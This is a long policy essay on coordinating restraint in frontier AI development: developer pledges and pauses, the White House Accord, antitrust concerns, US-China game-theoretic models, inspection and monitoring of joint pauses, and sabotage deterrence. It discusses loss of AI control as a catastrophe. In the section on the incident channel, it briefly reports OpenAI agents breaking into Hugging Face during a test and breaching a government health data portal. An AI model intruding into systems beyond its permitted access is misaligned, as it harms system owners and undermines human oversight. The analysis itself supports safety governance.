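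Since February 2026, developers have revised pledges, paused work and proposed rules. The table compares these steps by whether they depended on what others did, whether outsiders could observe them, and what a developer would lose by breaking them.

| Step | Conditional on others? | Observable? | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revised pause pledge, February | Yes, on its lead over competitors | Partly | Mainly reputation |
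| Endorsements of slower development, September | No specific action promised | Only the promise of outside evaluators | Mainly reputation |
| OpenAI's pause, September | No | Mostly through OpenAI's statements | Mainly reputation |
| Anthropic's training delay, November | No | Mostly through Anthropic's statements | Reputation, and legal risk if it misled investors |
| Amodei's proposed laws, November | Would apply to all developers near the frontier | Audits and embedded evaluators | Authorities could block training or release |
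| OpenAI's proposed shared limits, November | Yes, in that all would adopt them | Published perplexity scores and other tests | None specified |

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February, Semafor reported that the company had dropped that promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This protects Anthropic from the worst outcome in the game, in which it slows down alone and the danger remains. But it is a poor offer to rivals, because a competitor that wanted Anthropic to pause would first have to fall well behind. Under a pledge to pause if others did, the competitor could keep its position. The condition also rules out a pause when the race is closest, which is when firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* have the most to gain from pacing together.

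The September endorsements followed *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, then common limits among developers in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised evaluators too, while Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right." According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither man endorsed the whole plan. Nobody had promised to slow down by a specific amount.

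Evaluators can check whether a company has kept a specific promise, but their reports can also embarrass a company that asks for restraint. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in the autumn. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had a year earlier. Without an evaluator's access to internal data and staff, rivals could not tell whether a company that talked of slowing down had done so.

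OpenAI says its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost." A developer that ends such a pause early recovers the advantage it gave up, so the pause does not bind it. If rivals believe the pause happened, it may still show them that the developer is willing to give something up, as early payments did in laboratory experiments.

That is the main objection to Anthropic's training delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough. The newsletter also says that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October. If so, the disclosure is some evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also means the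 announcement on 30 November was only partly new.

WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day. The rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay because, according to Tech Trenches, funds that track the MSCI indexes had to buy the shares on the same day.

Anthropic is also testing a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research on making later ones more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. The wait is meant to give people time to study the model before it helps build its successor. Amodei wants the law to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer and to let a government agency extend it, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

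The difference between the two periods suggests how much restraint Anthropic thinks it can show alone without falling behind. Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Waiting 60 to 90 days before each new generation could erase a lead of that size, unless rivals also had to wait.

His other proposals would also turn voluntary steps into duties. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents. Government bodies or licensed third parties would test the models. Authorities could stop a company from training, using or releasing a model that posed an unacceptable risk or lacked safeguards to match its abilities. Amodei argues that only law can secure widespread compliance, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic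 Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Unlike a fine, the power to block a model takes away what a developer hoped to gain by defecting, so it can work even if no court would impose a fine of 10% of a company's value. But the authorities have to learn of a training run before it ends, so the proposal needs evaluators inside the companies.

Altman and Greg Brockman put more weight on agreement among developers. OpenAI argues that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and that every frontier laboratory should commit to never building superintelligence in a way that surrenders human control. The proposal addresses the fear of pausing alone, but it specifies no consequence for a developer that accepts the standard and then secretly violates it.

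### The White House Accord

The nearest thing to a joint promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Each company agreed to four layers of control:

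- Technical controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could pass their audits while meeting very different standards.

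The Accord also sets no limit on the speed of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company can follow all four steps while racing, so compliance doesn't count as cooperation in a game about pacing, though it could if the safety threshold depended mainly on internal safeguards.

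On 3 December, officials met the signatories and announced a timetable, according to CNA. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

These dates make the promise easier to check. On 1 January, outsiders can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor. Learning what the auditor discovers will be harder, because the announced steps do not include publishing the findings.

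Trump described the Accord as "morally binding," but it has no legal force. In the enforcement condition, a good auditor raises the probability of detection, d, but if the penalty f is zero, df is still zero. Any deterrent has to come from customers, investors or employees who hear about a failure, or from the government's ability to turn the promises into law later, which the Accord mentions as a possibility.

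### When a safety pact looks like a cartel

Developers could also face penalties for cooperating. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (the former xAI) and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

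Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei on the day his first essay appeared. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked for government support for a global effort. It is debatable whether this amounts to an agreement, since public approval of an idea is weaker evidence than a schedule the companies had worked out together.

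According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), the plaintiffs oppose a private agreement among competitors. They accept that each company may decide to slow down by itself, and that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

Under this distinction, a developer in the threshold game may pause unconditionally and bear the whole loss, but a conditional pledge such as "we will pause if you do" could look like an offer to collude. The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* sustain pacing the way price-fixing firms sustain a cartel, by watching each other and threatening to compete again if either cheats. Both firms in that model also profit from the agreement.

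The case for treating a safety pact differently from price-fixing is that the pact can also benefit people outside it. Price-fixing transfers money from customers to companies, while a pacing agreement gives subscribers slower improvements but, if the danger is real, a lower chance of catastrophe. American courts are wary of this kind of argument. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would endanger public safety.

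Amodei had anticipated the problem, suggesting in his September essay that the government could mediate talks between laboratories or issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting to give the public more confidence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

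The two positions are compatible if they concern different activities. A company can admit evaluators on its own, and publishing a safety method does not restrict anyone's output. Agreeing on a maximum speed or a date for starting the next training run is much closer to what the plaintiffs allege. Lawyers were still taking the risk seriously in November, when Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) published *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

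A law that set the pace of AI development for everyone would avoid the problem, since developers would be obeying the government instead of following an agreement with each other. It would also apply to developers that refused to join a voluntary pact.

### Whether restraint protects incumbents

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules to keep others out. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's earlier proposals would bring accusations of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made that accusation after Amodei's November essay. He argues, in comments reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and then shut others out. David Sacks has made the same complaint from inside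 the administration, calling it "regulatory capture".

The economics behind the charge are sound. Han and colleagues also warn that heavy regulation is harder on small start-ups than on large companies. An audit that costs the same for every company takes a larger share of a small company's budget.

Amodei's proposals partly address this concern. They would apply only to companies whose models are at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. He would also keep existing civil liability, so a company that had followed the rules could still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness. A company seeking only to protect itself would have reason to ask for rules that covered start-ups and shielded it from liability. However, a challenger would still face the full requirements just as it became a serious competitor.

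Unlike an audit, a speed limit restrains whoever is ahead. If a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the leaders by its full length and did not apply to the followers, it would erase half to three-quarters of the four-month lead over open-weight models that Epoch AI estimated in May. The objection that rules protect incumbents is therefore weaker against a waiting period than against expensive compliance procedures or a limit that stops everyone at the same level of capability. Under such a limit, the leaders would keep their existing customers, and no challenger could win them over with a more capable model.

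The Accord gives critics a further reason for suspicion because its six signatories are to meet to develop standards that may later become law, and their smaller competitors are not included. Opening the meetings to other developers and independent researchers would reduce the signatories' advantage without weakening the standards.

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. A regulator that can block a training run could use that power to favour one company or punish another. Amodei asks for clear procedures before the authorities intervene, but his embedded evaluators would watch the companies, not the regulator. His plan does allow more than one enforcer, because federal law would set a minimum and states could be stricter in many areas. A lenient federal regulator therefore could not excuse a developer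 from state rules, but an overzealous one could still block a safe model.

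## Agreements between states

A national law can slow every frontier developer in one country, but it does not bind developers elsewhere. The United States could restrain its own companies and still suffer a catastrophe caused by a Chinese system, and China faces the same risk from American systems. Whether the two governments could agree to hold back together depends partly on what each thinks it would gain by racing.

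### Which game the United States and China are in

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms-control agreement on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be very unstable. He reasoned that a country a few months behind might never catch up, so each would have a strong reason to break the agreement first. The commentator Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that a country cannot deter a rival from building superintelligence by threatening to build its own afterwards, because by then it would already have lost. Both arguments describe a prisoner's dilemma.

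*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes both men and argues that this is true only if the chance of catastrophe is low enough. In the essay's model, nothing changes if both countries pause. If only one races, it wins, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. The winner gains W and the loser loses W. But with probability p, the winner loses control of its AI, and both countries lose D.

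The table gives expected payoffs for the United States, with D set at 90. The numbers are illustrative.

| Choices | Prize 10, risk 5% | Prize 10, risk 20% | Prize 90, risk 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| US races, China pauses | 5 | −10 | 54 |
| US pauses, China races | −14 | −26 | −90 |
| Both race | −4.5 | −18 | −18 |
| Type of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game | Prisoner's dilemma |

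If China pauses, and the United States values winning at 10 and a catastrophe at −90, the United States gains by racing at a 5% risk of catastrophe but loses by racing at a 20% risk. Raising the value of winning to 90 makes racing at a 20% risk attractive again. In general, racing against a pausing rival is worthwhile if (1 − p)W > pD, where p is the risk of catastrophe, W is the value of winning, and D is the harm from a catastrophe. The risk must therefore be below W/(W + D), which is 10% when W is 10 and 50% when W is 90. Ash claims that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%," but this follows only if winning is at least as good as the catastrophe is bad.

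Even in the coordination game, the United States should pause only if it thinks the chance that China will pause is greater than (1 − p)W/(pD). This threshold is 44% for a prize (W) of 10 and a risk (p) of 20%.

The essay is right that a worse defeat cannot turn the coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that races against a pausing rival doesn't risk defeat. But a worse defeat does raise the trust a country needs in order to pause. If defeat meant a loss of 90 instead of 10, the United States would have to believe that China was at least 80% likely to pause. Aschenbrenner's fear of falling behind is therefore a good reason to demand strong verification, but it doesn't show that an agreement is impossible.

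Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it also raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy. The risk of war makes racing less attractive even to a country that is confident it can control its AI, because a rival that expects to lose the race might attack first.

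The essay's evidence about actual beliefs comes mostly from company leaders. Amodei and Musk have put the chance of doom at 10% or more, and Sam Altman has said that it is "not zero." But governments would have to sign the agreement, and their estimates are harder to establish. The essay cites Xi Jinping's reference to the risk of losing control but doesn't show how much weight he gives it. Leaders may also value superintelligence differently from their citizens. One reader of the essay pointed out that it could let people live almost forever instead of dying of old age, which might make a ruler more willing to gamble.

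The essay also assumes that two racers create no more danger than one. If one racer creates a 20% risk but two together create more than about 29%, then with a prize of 10 the United States would do better to pause even if China raced. This holds only if an American pause would considerably reduce the overall risk.

### When the country behind takes more risk

A country's position in the race also affects how much danger it will accept. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models two states that learn more about a dangerous technology over time. Each can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A disaster harms both states more than losing the race would harm either. In the model, enmity is the harm from losing relative to the harm from a disaster.

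A simplified example shows the choice facing the state that is behind (the laggard). Suppose it will lose if it waits, and a disaster would reduce its payoff by 100.

| Cost of losing | Chance of winning by deploying now | Chance of disaster | Payoff from deploying | Payoff from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 15% | −47.5 | −50 |
| 30 | 20% | 15% | −34.5 | −30 |
| 50 | 5% | 15% | −55 | −50 |
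| 50 | 20% | 25% | −52.5 | −50 |

A laggard in the race gambles on a risky deployment only when losing would be very bad for it and its technology gives it a reasonable chance of winning. Under those conditions, catching up can reduce the shared risk, because the laggard can then deploy an equally powerful version more safely. Otherwise, the laggard waits while it is behind, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. Policies that hold a rival back, such as export controls, could therefore reduce the danger or increase it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that participants were more inclined to choose unsafe development when they were behind, although the effect was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis.

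The example also shows how safety research can backfire. If researchers reduce the chance of disaster from 25% to 15%, a laggard that would have waited now deploys, and the danger from its technology rises from zero to 15%. This is less of a problem between bitter enemies, who may be willing to deploy even without the improvement. Between milder rivals, a small safety improvement can do more harm than a large one.

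In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a bargain that would give the laggard a better alternative to gambling. The laggard would promise not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader would share other discoveries in return. For AI, that could mean access to medical or scientific tools in exchange for staying out of the race to superintelligence. The leader would have to be confident that the tools it shared would not help the laggard catch up.

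### What rivals should know about each other

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, ask whether states behave more safely when they know each other's capabilities. In their model, each state divides its effort between safety and performance. Putting more effort into safety makes a state's technology less likely to cause a disaster if it wins, but also makes the state less likely to win.

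The risk that the leading state takes depends on the size of its capability advantage. Suppose that the better performer always wins, that both states know each other's capabilities, and that full safety reduces performance by one unit. If losing is 90% as bad as a disaster, a leader with an advantage of 0.9 can choose full safety and still win. A leader with an advantage of 0.45 chooses a version with a 50% chance of disaster, and a leader with an advantage of 0.09 chooses one with a 90% chance.

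If states know only their own capability, a strong state can be careful because it is probably ahead, while a weak one takes more risks. Publishing both capabilities makes rivals more careful when they are far apart but less careful when they are close. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive a small lead is. In the paper's main example, public information is safer if a performance lead of 0.1 wins less than about 65% of the time, and secrecy is safer if it wins more often.

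The Cold War illustrates both effects. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build missiles, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have slowed that race. But when the Soviet Union openly demonstrated its progress by launching the satellite Sputnik, the United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite about four months later. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

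The result seems to contradict *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which seeing a rival's progress makes pacing easier. The results differ because firms in that model can respond to each other over time, whereas the states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model choose their level of safety once. Information about a close rival is therefore most useful when both sides already have an agreement and can use the information to enforce it. Without an agreement, each side may only learn that it could win by hurrying.

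### If one country slows down alone

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends the takeoff model described earlier to two countries. The follower starts six months behind the leader, and 81% of its initial progress comes from learning from the leader's work (diffusion). Diffusion slows as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

In a simplified version of the model, the follower's own research advances at a constant speed a, diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, and the gap is G when the leader stops. The follower catches up after

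ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

months. For a six-month lead to last 12 months, diffusion must initially contribute nearly four times as much as the follower's own research.

Gan's calibration gives an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. A 12-month pause lowers it to 29% if only the leader pauses and to 27% if both do. The main benefit of the follower's agreement is therefore that the pause can last longer. The leader would lose its lead if it paused alone for more than 12 months, but a joint pause could last 24 months and lower the risk to 7%.

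These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country completes the takeoff period, for example because it uses its AI to protect everyone. If the second country's development stays dangerous after that, the chance of catastrophe is 79% even with a 24-month joint pause.

Domestic rules can also backfire when a foreign rival keeps racing. One rule Gan tests requires researchers to use a model from several months earlier, similar to Amodei's proposed wait before a new model can help build its successor. The rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 68% if nobody else is racing, but raises the worldwide probability from 80% to 87% if a follower is racing. The delay comes mostly near the end of the takeoff period, when each month is most dangerous and the follower can catch up with the leader.

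A rule that spreads the delay more evenly does better. If the leader spends 5% of its computing power on capability research and 25% on safety throughout, the worldwide probability falls to 41%. Gan's results don't predict the effect of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggested, but they show that the timing of a domestic delay matters as well as its length.

### What inspectors would check

A joint pause requires each country to know whether the other is complying. In Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a test case, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited facilities.

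The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) *Summary* (2026) of a paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart sets out three goals for verification. The table combines these goals with the measures in Plan A and adds the main way each check could fail.

| What the other side needs to know | What a country would declare or show | How it could still cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | The number and location of its chips, which inspectors count | Hide a data centre |
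| Whether they are training a frontier model | Its training runs and records, which inspectors audit | Disguise training as ordinary use |
| What its models can do | The results of certified tests | Withhold its best model from testing |

Better algorithms let a country get more from the chips it has, so a pause has to cover some research as well as large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses how to verify limits on research, which is harder. Inspectors can count machines, but an idea for training a model more efficiently may exist only in a few researchers' heads.

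Nuclear inspections have an advantage over AI inspections because inspectors can estimate a country's breakout time (how long it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb) and schedule their visits accordingly. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out that computations leave no physical traces and that nobody can predict improvements in AI with similar accuracy.

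Inspections could also reveal secrets. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that China cannot accept an agreement that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights (trained parameters) or training processes. Counting chips would expose less confidential information, but would also give inspectors less evidence of how the chips were being used. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, analyses several possible agreements under pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics, because governments may refuse an agreement they cannot verify.

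Inspectors also have to find a violation while the other country can still respond. Detection time plus the time the other country needs to restart its own programme must be shorter than the time the violator needs to catch up. If catching up takes 12 months and restarting takes two, inspectors have less than ten months to detect the violation.

### How compute growth shortens the time to respond

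That limit becomes stricter during a pause. Even if both countries keep their agreement and their capabilities stay the same, they continue to add chips, so a country that starts cheating later can catch up faster. In Gan's main example, computing power doubles every six months, and a follower that cheats after a year of compliance catches up in 8.6 months instead of 12. Inspectors who take ten months to find a violation would be in time if the cheating began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year later.

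Gan then calculates how much monitoring would make cheating unprofitable. In the example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race. A cheat who gets caught in time also ends up with 1.0, because the other country restarts. If d is the chance of getting caught in time, cheating doesn't pay when

1.0d + 3.2(1 − d) ≤ 2.5,

which requires a d of at least 32%. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors must work more intensively to keep that chance at 32%. But neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, because that is all it gains by cooperating instead of racing.

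| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower could catch up in 6.89 months. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but at least one would rather race than do so. Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years.

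Changing the assumptions can extend the agreement or prevent it from starting.

| Change to the main example | Agreement can hold until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | Month 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months instead of no time | Month 10.9 |
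| Computing power doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It cannot start |

In the last row, a follower that is six months behind but has the same computing power can catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement between such near equals could start only if monitoring became much cheaper. Countries could also lengthen the catch-up time by limiting the number of new chips, although this would also reduce the computing power available for ordinary uses of AI.

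Gan's dates depend heavily on payoffs that nobody has measured. The example assumes that a race has a 40% chance of causing catastrophe, but in the takeoff model, a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance. At 80%, a country that caught its rival cheating would do better to stay paused than to restart, so its threat to restart would not be believable. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research has made racing less dangerous, and the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4. If the risk is much lower, the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement lasts almost no time at the original monitoring cost.

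A country might also cheat even when cheating is unprofitable, and with a 32% chance of being caught in time, it would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting a cheater's chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it would be willing to pay. Governments that feared a single breakout might pay more than Gan assumes, but they would also want more certainty than the deterrence condition provides.

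The assumption that a follower wins by overtaking a paused leader is also debatable. In Gan's calibration, the leader still finishes the takeoff period first after it restarts, even if the follower has cheated from the beginning. How soon the follower overtakes therefore matters most if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it to attack.

The countries also need to agree on when to end the pause. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that it remains unclear which conditions should decide this. A fixed date lets each side plan ahead but may arrive before safety research is ready. A condition based on safety could make the pause last longer than monitoring can sustain it.

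### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Restarting as a punishment also endangers the punisher, because it joins a dangerous race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that countries instead threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. They argue that such a standoff already exists, because no great power could safely ignore a rival that was about to dominate it or to lose control of its own AI.

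This threat could work without a treaty, and a country could carry it out without building a dangerous system of its own. With the payoffs from Gan's example, a penalty that reduced a caught cheater's payoff from 1.0 to zero would lower the required chance of detection from 32% to 22%. Rivals would still have to discover the project in time, and the calculation leaves out any retaliation by the target.

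A bid for dominance is hard to detect because it may look much like ordinary commercial development. Observers can see large data centres, but can't tell from them how close a project is to a breakthrough, which might come from a better algorithm on existing machines. Rivals also have to agree on what they are forbidding. If the prohibition is vague, a country may violate it unknowingly, or may be attacked even though it was not seeking dominance.

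The same uncertainty creates a danger of escalation. A country whose project was attacked might retaliate, especially if it could not tell whether the attack would stop there. Between nuclear powers, a mistake could cause a nuclear catastrophe. Rivals that feared losing the ability to disable a project would have a reason to act early, on weaker evidence. The target would have a reason to hide or protect its work, which would make detection even harder. If an attack is likely to bring serious retaliation, the target may doubt that its rivals would act at all.

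Supporters can reply that these dangers exist with or without a formal doctrine, since states already fear each other's AI programmes. Clear warnings and agreed limits would at least make a misunderstanding less likely. But agreed limits need much of the verification that a treaty does, so the threat is a weak substitute for inspections. The threat might work better alongside inspections, as punishment for a violation that both sides could recognise.

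### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have so far agreed to discuss AI but not to limit it. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in late September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was due to meet by November.

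The two governments described the arrangement somewhat differently. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (The Express Tribune, 2026). *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026) also reflects a more general emphasis on developing the technology. The different names need not mean that the governments disagree. Neither account includes a limit on capabilities or a system of inspections.

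The White House gave no launch date for the incident channel and did not say which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the announcement.

In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the American broadcaster VOA, experts suggested what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, said a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. OpenAI's agents have already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

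Triolo also noted that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they share the report. The voluntary White House Accord covers only American companies, so it cannot substitute for a Chinese reporting requirement.

A working channel could prevent a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, which would reduce the danger of escalation. It would do little to expose deliberate cheating, since the cheating government would have to report itself. In the threshold game, the channel might increase trust, but neither side can yet learn from it whether the other is pacing.

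*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published on 11 November by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two countries had established the dialogue and were still setting up the incident channel. He expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control. He did not describe any session that had taken place, and whether the exchange due by November happened remains unconfirmed.

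Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most that current relations allow. He argued that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In Gan's model, an agreement is hardest to sustain in this situation, because a close rival leaves little time to respond to cheating.

Chatham House is similarly pessimistic about enforceable agreements. It argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its industry through a treaty when it can regulate at home. That argument is incomplete, because American regulation cannot restrain Chinese developers. If the American government believed that a Chinese system could cause a catastrophe, it would want China to restrain its developers, and it would probably have to offer restraint of its own in return.

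A crisis might make both governments more willing to agree. Chatham House notes that the Chernobyl disaster led to international rules on nuclear safety and the 2008 financial crisis to stricter financial regulation. But the first serious AI crisis could be the catastrophe an agreement was supposed to prevent. Smaller losses may not help either, since in Milinski and Innocenti's experiment they did not make groups more likely to reach their final target. Even after a survivable crisis, governments could not begin a verified pause until they had working inspection methods and a list of chips to inspect. They could start preparing both now without first agreeing to a pause.

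## Overlapping ties among developers, states and compute suppliers

The companies that make, own and rent out AI chips already know much of what an international inspector would want to know. Nvidia knows who buys its processors, and a cloud provider knows how many of them each customer is using. These suppliers also deal with several rival developers at once, under the laws of competing governments. A model with one group and one shared target leaves out these ties.

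### Players who take part in several games

Santos and Pacheco extended their threshold game to players in a network. Each player forms a group with everyone it is directly linked to, and also belongs to the groups centred on those neighbours. A player with five links therefore plays six games. In each game it has an endowment at stake and a cost to pay, and its earnings are the total from all six.

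One study compared a population of equals with a scale-free network, in which most players have few links and a few hubs have very many. Both populations had 500 players and an average group size of seven. When every group needed three cooperators and the risk was high, the scale-free network had a clearly larger stable share of cooperators and a slightly lower tipping point. When the number of cooperators needed was instead three-sevenths of the group's size, the network still helped, but less.

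This is because large and small groups help cooperation in different ways. The table shows the results of the pivotal condition when everyone in a large population plays in groups of the same size, with c = 0.1 and r = 0.5.

| Group size | Cooperators needed | Tipping point | Stable share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 31% | 92% |
| 7 | 3 | 17% | 54% |
| 21 | 3 | 5% | 17% |
| 4 | 2 | 8% | 69% |
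| 21 | 9 | none | 0 |

If every group needs three cooperators, cooperation starts easily in large groups but involves few of their members. It is harder to start in small groups, but nearly everyone then takes part. A scale-free network contains both large and small groups. A cooperating hub is at the centre of a large group that easily reaches its target, so the hub earns a lot and players from small groups copy it, which can move their groups past the higher tipping point. The last two rows show why the effect is weaker when M grows with the group. A group of 21 then needs nine cooperators, which it cannot sustain at this cost and risk, so the hub is less successful and others have less reason to copy it.

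Hubs can spread defection in the same way. Suppose each player has an endowment of 100 in every game and cooperating costs 10. A hub with 20 links plays 21 games, so if all its groups succeed, it earns 1,890 by cooperating and 2,100 by defecting. A player with three links plays four games and earns at most 400. Others copy the hub mainly because it plays more games, whichever strategy it uses. If its neighbours copy its defection and all 21 groups fail, a defecting hub still earns 1,050 on average at a 50% risk. The risk would have to exceed about 83% for the hub to earn less on average than a cooperator with three links whose groups all succeed.

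*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to the AI race model from *To regulate or not*. Each developer raced separately against each of its neighbours and tended to copy neighbours who earned more. In short races, where the final prize outweighs earnings along the way, scale-free networks reduced unsafe development, and hubs were safer than other developers. In long races, hubs preferred unsafe development whether or not it was best for the group.

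The researchers then made some players always act safely, starting with those that had the most links. In long races, converting only the largest hub, 0.1% of the population, was usually enough to make everybody act safely. When the risk was low, this also suppressed development that would have been worth its dangers.

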